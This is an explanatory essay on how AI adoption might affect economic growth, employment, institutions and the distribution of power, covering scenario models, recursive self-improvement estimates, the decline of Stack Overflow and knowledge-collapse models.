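In a paper for Anthropic, Korinek and colleagues calculate how three rates of AI adoption would affect the American economy by 2030. They give no probabilities for these rates. Anthropic profits if people expect AI to matter, but readers can check the results because the paper includes its inputs, and they can also try different ones.

Each scenario calculates the share of work done with AI by multiplying the share of work that AI can affect by the share of those cases in which people use it. In mid-2026 the two shares were about 14% and 10%, so people did about 1.4% of their work with AI. In the extreme scenario they reach 50% and 60%, so people do 30% of all work with AI, or almost half of cognitive work.

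| By 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity where people use AI | 1.35 times | 1.6 times | 2.2 times |
| AI use that replaces workers | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP compared with no AI | 1.6% higher | 8.3% higher | 32.4% higher |
| Unemployment | 0.1 points higher | 4.6% | Nearly 12% |
| Workers' share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

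The unemployment figures for the two larger scenarios come from Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). In the extreme scenario, annual growth reaches 15%, about the threshold in Moll's bet. Cognitive jobs pay 11.5% less than they would have without AI, while other jobs pay 34% more because they become the bottleneck.

Growth of 15% probably could not last in this model, because it leaves out advances in robotics and AI would eventually run out of new work to take over. Korinek and colleagues also find that faster research raises labour productivity by well under 1% by 2030 in every scenario. The effect is small partly because the model keeps research dependent on physical tasks and omits some of the ways better AI leads to still better AI, so they call the result a likely lower bound.

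Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* reports that some economists who reviewed the model considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what is already visible. More than one said the model may underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress. In a survey of what 10,980 American adults expected from AI, the typical answers implied something close to the substantial scenario, and about a tenth of respondents gave answers in line with the extreme one.

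RAND compared a world in which AI only assists people with one in which it can replace them completely. Across many simulations, full replacement added an average of 3.8 percentage points to annual growth. The median was 2.6 points, so a minority of very fast simulations pulled the average up. RAND treats these figures as an upper limit on the benefits because it assumed that companies manage to make fully autonomous AI safe and put it to use.

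### Whether AI can speed up its own development

Anthropic says that its extreme scenario would probably require recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when this would become self-sustaining, so that progress kept accelerating without more researchers or more chips. They multiply three quantities:

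- how much algorithms improve when research effort increases by 1% (about 1%)
- how much research effort increases when AI becomes more capable
- how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve.

Progress accelerates by itself if the product is greater than 1. The measure of capability is an index from Epoch AI on which Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. On that scale the third quantity is about 6.5, so the second has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. That means each extra point of capability would have to make AI research about 15% more productive.

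Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point of improvement in the best Claude model actually raised productivity by 9%. The model gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Opus 4.8. Anthropic's staff reported that AI had made them about four times as productive, and the sixteenth root of 4 is about 1.09. To meet the threshold, their productivity would have had to rise more than ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. They also expect the gain per point to be rising, so the loop might become strong enough later, though it was too weak over that period.

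There are signs of such a rise. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used by its own coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. In an Anthropic comparison, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models. But AI research may need ever larger experiments, which require chips that more thinking can't replace. Local opposition also stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

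Even a self-sustaining loop might do little for the wider economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which help produce everything else. AI could rapidly get better at optimising code and proving theorems, where a computer can check the results, while improving slowly at running a building site. They consider this narrow acceleration more likely in the near term. Growth could also come in spurts that end when AI has improved every part of the process it is good at and the remaining parts limit further progress.

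In another feedback loop, more capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which produce more capable AI. This can happen inside one company long before it shows in national output. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the chance of a self-sustaining software loop at roughly even, but their conservative case does not depend on one.

### Evidence that would favour each side

More capable AI would no longer settle the argument over how fast the economy could grow. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners reconsider slow timelines once AI systems can complete software projects of several weeks on their own, or once they automate more than half of AI research. These are sensible tests of ability, but Moll and Imas already accept that AI's abilities are growing explosively and still consider 4–5% growth a more reasonable baseline than double digits. Asterisk Magazine's *Why can't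 technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) reports that the two groups still disagree widely even when they have an incentive to agree, perhaps because they start from different beliefs about how economies change.

The share of work people do with AI is a more useful measure. To get from 1.4% in mid-2026 to the extreme scenario's 30% at the start of 2030, that share would have to multiply by about 2.4 every year. The yearly factor would be about 1.85 in the substantial scenario and about 1.35 in the modest one. Two or three years of consistent surveys should distinguish the three scenarios.

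If AI makes software, legal advice and design much cheaper, changes in spending would reveal the elasticity. If people buy so much more of these products that the products' share of total spending holds steady or rises, the elasticity is around 1 or above, and the faster forecasts become more plausible. If that share shrinks, as farming's did, while housing, care and restaurants take up more of people's budgets, Moll and Imas are probably right about the next decade. Prices and spending in individual industries should show this before national growth figures do.

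The main indicators to watch for the industrial expansion are the price of a robot that can do an ordinary manual job without supervision and the time it takes to build a factory or power plant. Growth of 30% a year requires the stock of productive equipment to double in less than three years. If robots became cheap but new plants still took three years to build and longer to get permits, physical output could not grow that fast. If a country cut construction times to a few months, that would be strong evidence that such growth is possible, even if the country's GDP had not yet changed much.

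In AI research, the productivity gain from each extra point of capability would have to rise from 9% to above 15%, and gains would also have to appear outside mathematics and software. AI companies could help to show whether this is happening by publishing how much computing they use for AI researchers, experiments and training, as Cunningham and colleagues ask them to do. Growth in national output would be the last sign to appear, and it can mislead before then because building data centres raises it before anyone works faster. Still, one year of 15% growth per person would be hard to explain unless people were working faster. If no such year occurs by the end of 2033, Moll would win the bet, but that would be little evidence about the 2040s.

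## How rapid change would affect institutions and the distribution of power

If AI fitted a century of progress into a decade, people would have a tenth of the usual time to respond to each new development. The inventions might be the same ones that would otherwise have arrived by 2125, and they might make the world just as rich, but some responses, such as educating children, would still take as long as they do now.

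### The Cuban Missile Crisis in 31 hours

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the years from 1925 to 2025 running ten times faster. The Second World War lasts about seven months. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban Missile Crisis takes 31 hours instead of thirteen days, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Vasili Arkhipov, an officer on a Soviet submarine, has less than an hour to talk his captain out of firing a nuclear torpedo.

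If people also thought and talked ten times faster, they would make the same decisions and history would turn out the same. The danger comes from technology speeding up while people don't. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to a century in which technology advances at its actual rate but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, took part in the negotiations. He later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". Many of the president's advisers at first favoured an air strike, and it took them several days to settle on a naval blockade.

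The thought experiment is better as an illustration than as a forecast. The pace of the Cuban missile crisis depended partly on ships and diplomats, and faster research would not by itself speed up the ships. Rapid progress would more likely mean that governments face more crises at once, each lasting about as long as before, although new weapons could shorten some of them, as missiles already have.

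A whole brain emulation running at ten times human speed could fit thirteen days of deliberation into those 31 hours, and an AI system could read every relevant file in minutes. But a president would still need time to understand the advice and decide whether to trust it. A government that found this too slow could let the machines decide, but it would give up some human control.

### What keeps its pace

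Many institutions run on a timetable that the law or human biology sets.

| Process | Usual length | Years' worth of change at ten times the pace | What AI could not speed up |
|---|---|---|---|
| US presidential term | 4 years | 40 | The interval between elections |
| Schooling from age 5 to 18 | 13 years | 130 | Growing up |
| *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, from lawsuit to appeal ruling | Over 6 years | Over 60 | Each side's chance to reply |
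| Two-year trial of a policy | 2 years | 20 | Waiting for the results |

Institutions learn largely by trial and error, which becomes much less useful when conditions change before a trial ends. For example, a government might test a retraining scheme for two years and find that it works, but by then the jobs it trained people for could be as outdated as jobs from twenty years ago are now.

AI could speed up the thinking in each of these processes. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest it could forecast the effects of policies, check arguments, and find agreements that rival governments would accept. It may also help people change their minds. In one experiment they cite, short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted a couple of months.

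But Amdahl's law also applies to governments. If a new regulation takes three months of analysis and drafting and nine months of consultation, hearings and votes, then even if the analysis and drafting were 100 times faster, the whole process would still take just over nine months. Governments may also not use the advice available to them. Officials often choose advisers who are loyal or already agree with them. In 2025, civil servants in sensitive American and British posts could not easily use the best publicly available models.

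### Costs for displaced workers

An occupation can shrink without forcing many people out if it shrinks slowly. If people work for forty years and the workforce has an even mix of ages, about 2.5% retire each year. Halving the occupation over forty years means losing about 1.7% a year, which employers can do just by hiring fewer young people. Halving it over four years means losing about 16% a year, and most of those people would have to leave in mid-career.

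How much workers lose when their jobs disappear depends on how quickly they can find other work. If 10 million people lose their jobs and the rest of the economy can absorb one million of them a year, it would take ten years for all of them to find work.

| Period over which the jobs disappear | Most people out of work at once | Total years out of work |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | None | None |
| 5 years | 5 million | 25 million |
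| 2 years | 8 million | 40 million |
| 1 year | 9 million | 45 million |

Every row has the same number of lost jobs. *Too fast to adjust* (2026) uses American data on employment and federal job-training programmes to study this kind of limit, which it calls finite adjustment capacity.

The best-known evidence on sudden job losses comes from trade. American imports from China grew very quickly in the 1990s and 2000s. In *The China Syndrome* (2013), the economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared local areas whose industries faced different amounts of Chinese competition. The more exposed areas had higher unemployment and lower wages, and the imports accounted for about a quarter of the fall in American manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007. They later found that the damage to those areas lasted until at least 2019, although the growth in imports had levelled off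 around 2010. Other economists calculate that the country as a whole gained from the trade, but those gains did little to help towns that lost their main employer.

These studies show that a large and rapid change can harm some places for a long time. They do not separate the effect of speed from the effect of size, since nobody observed the same imports arriving over fifty years. Office workers displaced by AI may have more employers nearby, because office work is less concentrated in single-industry towns than furniture making was. But if AI affects most office jobs at once, fewer occupations will be hiring, and a digital mind that can learn any job may also take any newly created jobs. In that case the economy might absorb far fewer than a million people a year.

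Measured effects on employment are still small, but in Anthropic's extreme scenario jobs would disappear much faster than retirement could accommodate.

### How a lead in time becomes a lead in power

A company or country that is six months ahead gains more from its lead when everything is moving faster. If two rivals follow the same path and both grow at a steady rate g, and one is c years ahead, the leader is always

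e^(g × c)

times as far along. In an economy growing at 2% a year, a six-month lead is worth about 1%. Genewein and colleagues' estimate is that effective computing power for AI grows tenfold a year, which makes the same lead worth a factor of 3.2. At a hundredfold a year, it would be worth a factor of 10.

If growth itself keeps speeding up, even the ratio between the two gets larger. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of two economies that grow as e^(t²), one of them a single unit of time ahead. The ratio between them is

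e^((t + 1)²) ÷ e^(t²) = e^(2t + 1),

which is about 20 when t is 1 and nearly 150 when t is 2. The follower is doing just what the leader did and still falls further behind.

In Cunningham and colleagues' model, an AI developer's lead would widen if the feedback from AI progress to further progress were strong enough to make that progress self-sustaining. If the feedback is below that threshold and researchers and chips stay fixed, algorithms improve more slowly over time, so a lead would shrink in proportion. They estimated that the feedback was still too weak for leads to widen.

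A temporary lead could become permanent if the leader used it to take things that others cannot easily get back. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention scarce minerals, sites for power stations, patents and influence over regulation. Their most serious example is an automated army and police force that obeys one person. Even dictators depend on soldiers and officials, who may refuse orders or change sides, and an automated force would remove that check. If someone could build such a force within a year or two, it might be ready before the next election or before any court had ruled on it.

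The main limit on a leader's advantage is that others can copy it. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, trail the best closed models by months, so many organisations soon get abilities that were once exclusive. Prices also fall quickly. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if the cost of a fixed amount of AI work keeps falling fourfold a year, a job costing $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and under $1,000 in ten.

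This protects people better in some fields than in others. A school does not need the best model to teach chemistry, even if a richer school has it. A bank defending itself against hackers may need a model at least as good as theirs, and Genewein and colleagues make an exception for such contests. If progress speeds up, a constant delay of a few months also means a larger gap in ability.

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model still needs chips to run it. A company with 100,000 servers can run a thousand times as many copies as a university with 100. Open-weight models therefore spread knowledge and skill more evenly than the capacity to get work done.

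### Fewer questions in public

People have long added to the public record by answering one another's questions. Stack Overflow, a website where programmers do this, received 207,169 questions in March 2014, its busiest month, and 969 in September 2026, according to KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026). It received 109,120 in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

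The decline began before ChatGPT appeared, by which time the total had already fallen by 47% from its peak. Many users blame the site's harsh treatment of beginners. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) cites research in which 49% of sampled posts by new users ran into obstacles such as closure, unexplained negative scores or no reply. But annual totals stayed above 1.3 million through 2022, then fell to about 109,000 in 2025. The monthly total has dropped by 99% since ChatGPT appeared, and so steep a fall is hard to explain without AI.

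At first people mainly stopped asking common questions. Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?* reports that questions on existing topics fell by 13.4% in the months after ChatGPT's launch, while questions that combined topics in new ways rose by 3.9%. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, followed the site for three years after the launch. The share of Python questions they classed as advanced rose from 15% to 54%, while the share of basic questions fell from about a third to 7%.

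Even so, if the Python shares held for the whole site, the number of advanced questions fell by roughly 80%, from about 16,000 in November 2022 to about 3,000 a month in late 2025. Experts also seem to be leaving. The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026) describes a University of Auckland study of 24,304 contributors, in which users with the highest reputations withdrew disproportionately.

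Reddit did not follow the same path. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) compared 26 Reddit communities that give advice on practical matters such as law and personal finance with 90 hobby communities. Over the six months after ChatGPT's launch, posts in the advice communities rose by an estimated 5.1% relative to the hobby communities, and the results rule out a relative fall of more than 3.4%. The study also repeated the comparison at 66 earlier dates, when ChatGPT could have had no effect, and found differences as large as those that other studies had attributed to ChatGPT. However, its main comparison ends in May 2023, when far fewer people used chatbots.

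AI also affects how many people visit reference sites. In May 2024, Google began showing most American users AI Overviews, written summaries above the search results. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) compares English Wikipedia articles with their German and French versions, whose readers mostly did not yet see the summaries, and finds that search traffic to the English articles fell substantially relative to the others. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) estimates the loss at about 15%. Southern (2026), in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic*, reports that a University of Washington paper puts it at only 5%. Google disputes the measure used. Losing readers is less serious than losing writers, but it could lead to that too, because Wikipedia recruits its writers from among its readers.

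Stack Overflow says that the knowledge has not disappeared, but people have changed how they get it. In a statement quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), the company says that 64% of developers in its survey visit less often for simple questions, while some come to check answers from AI. It has also launched a site where AI agents share solutions. The company has an interest in sounding healthy, but its archive of about 24 million questions does remain available.

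Digital minds have less new material to absorb when people ask chatbots questions they would once have asked in public. A programmer who asks a chatbot how to fix a fault in software released last month leaves no public answer for others, or for the next model, to learn from. AI systems can partly make up for this by reading the program's documentation and testing solutions themselves. The AI company may also keep a record of the conversation, but then a few companies hold knowledge that everyone used to be able to read.

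### The knowledge collapse model

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) uses a mathematical model to examine how far such a decline could go. In the model, a good decision needs two kinds of knowledge. General knowledge is useful to everyone, such as how shares and bonds work. Context-specific knowledge concerns one person's situation, such as how soon an investor will need the money. Each is worth more when combined with the other.

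People acquire knowledge about their own problems and general knowledge through the same effort. An engineer who tracks down a rare fault fixes one system and also learns something that would help others. The engineer gets little of the benefit to others, so even without AI, people put in less effort than would be best for society. An AI agent that gives accurate personal advice reduces the reason to make that effort, so the supply of general knowledge shrinks.

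Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, give a simplified version in which the stock of general knowledge G changes each period to

G' = (1 − δ) × G + λ × e,

where e is people's average effort, λ is how much that effort adds to the stock, and δ is the share of knowledge that goes out of date.

A made-up example shows how this can produce a tipping point. Let δ and λ both be 0.1. If everyone makes an effort of 1, G rises towards 1, and if nobody makes any, it falls towards 0. Let the benefit of learning be G × (1 − a), where a is the accuracy of the AI's advice, and let the burden of learning be 0.2. People learn only if the benefit exceeds the burden, which means G must be greater than 0.2/(1 − a).

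| Accuracy of AI advice (a) | Stock of knowledge needed to keep people learning |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 0.75 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 or more | Out of reach |

A society with a stock of 0.6 recovers fully if a is 0.5. If a is 0.75, the same society stops learning and its general knowledge gradually disappears. The AI's advice then becomes useless, because nobody has the general knowledge needed to apply it.

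Faster change makes a collapse more likely in this example because knowledge goes out of date sooner. If it goes out of date twice as fast, δ rises to 0.2 and the stock cannot exceed 0.5. Collapse then becomes unavoidable at an accuracy of 0.6 instead of 0.8.

The result depends heavily on how sharply people cut back their effort. In the example, they stop learning once it is no longer worth the effort. Kallel and El Louadi point out that nobody has measured this response, and that people may spend the time they save on harder problems whose solutions add to public knowledge. Where learning is compulsory, as in medical training, the Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) predicts that AI will erode knowledge without eliminating it.

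The basic model also assumes that AI adds nothing to general knowledge, which is no longer true in mathematics, where AI has helped to prove new theorems. Acemoglu and colleagues consider a version in which AI generates some knowledge of its own. A collapse can still happen in that version, but some general knowledge remains. The amount would depend on how well AI can learn without people, and outside mathematics and software this often requires new observations of the physical world.

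### Faster institutions and wider access

Governments could prepare for rapid change by starting slow processes early. Treaties take years to negotiate, and voters and boards choose leaders for years at a time, so people may need to agree on treaties and choose leaders before AI progress speeds up. MacAskill and Moorhouse also propose training officials to use AI, making it easier for them to get secure versions of the best models, and agreeing in advance on a trigger for emergency plans. One possible trigger is AI doing half the work of machine learning researchers.

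Speeding up institutions is risky because some delays exist for good reasons. A consultation period gives people time to notice that a rule would harm them, and an appeal can correct a judge's mistake. If AI drafts laws faster than legislators can read them, they will approve things they do not understand. AI advice can also mislead politicians if it is tailored to what they want to hear.

Wider access to AI would make it harder for one group to use a lead against everyone else. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries and giving as many people as possible access to advanced advice. But the same access could help someone design a biological weapon, and nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Companies can refuse dangerous requests when they run a model on their own computers, but this leaves them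 with more power.

Before they know who will win, rivals could also agree to share the benefits. If the United States and China each prefer a guaranteed 20% of future resources to a 20% chance of controlling everything, both gain by promising now to share. The winner would have no reason to make that promise afterwards and might break one made earlier, so an agreement would need some means of enforcement.

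The simplest way to protect the public record is to add more of what people learn to it. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, better sharing of human knowledge always makes people better off, but more accurate AI does not always do so. For example, forums could let users publish useful exchanges with a chatbot after removing private details. Someone would still have to check the answers, and the experts who used to do that unpaid are among the people leaving the forums.

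In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues model an AI system that gathers people's beliefs and feeds a summary back to them. If the system updates too quickly, no weighting of its training data reliably improves what people learn across a wide range of conditions. A slower system can reliably improve learning, as can systems that each learn from one local group or topic. Replacing the local systems with a single global one makes learning worse on at least one topic.

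### Slowing down

MacAskill and Moorhouse describe three proposals for slowing AI itself. The leading country could build a long lead and use it to proceed carefully, though this would concentrate power in that country and require others to trust it. Governments could require companies to test models before release, but a country that did this alone would mostly help its competitors. Researchers could also speed up progress now so that less is left for a sudden burst later, though that burst would also come sooner.

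Acemoglu and colleagues make a more unusual proposal, to limit how accurate AI advice may be. The Stone Center describes a policy that would temporarily ban AI agents while public knowledge recovers, then permanently cap their accuracy. Patients would understandably object to deliberately worse medical advice, and Kallel and El Louadi consider the remedy politically infeasible. Regulators would also have to know how sharply people cut back their learning, which nobody has measured.

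The general objection to slowing down is that it postpones the benefits as well as the harms. Cancer kills about ten million people a year. If AI led to treatments that prevented one in ten of those deaths, each year of delay would mean about a million more deaths. Societies also tend to spend more on safety as incomes rise, so slower growth could leave people less protected for longer.

A delay can still do more good than harm if it makes a catastrophe less likely. Suppose the catastrophe would kill a billion people and a year's delay would lead to a million deaths. The delay would be expected to save more lives than it lost if it lowered the probability of the catastrophe by more than 0.1 percentage points. People who disagree about slowing down often disagree about how much a delay would lower that probability, and there is no good way to measure it.

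The harm from delaying AI also depends on when the delay happens. In the earlier example of a drug programme, most of the time saved came from the first tenfold speed-up in thinking. If other research is similar, a pause after AI had become very good would postpone much less medical progress than a pause today. Governments could also use existing models to speed up trials and approvals while slowing the development of more powerful ones.
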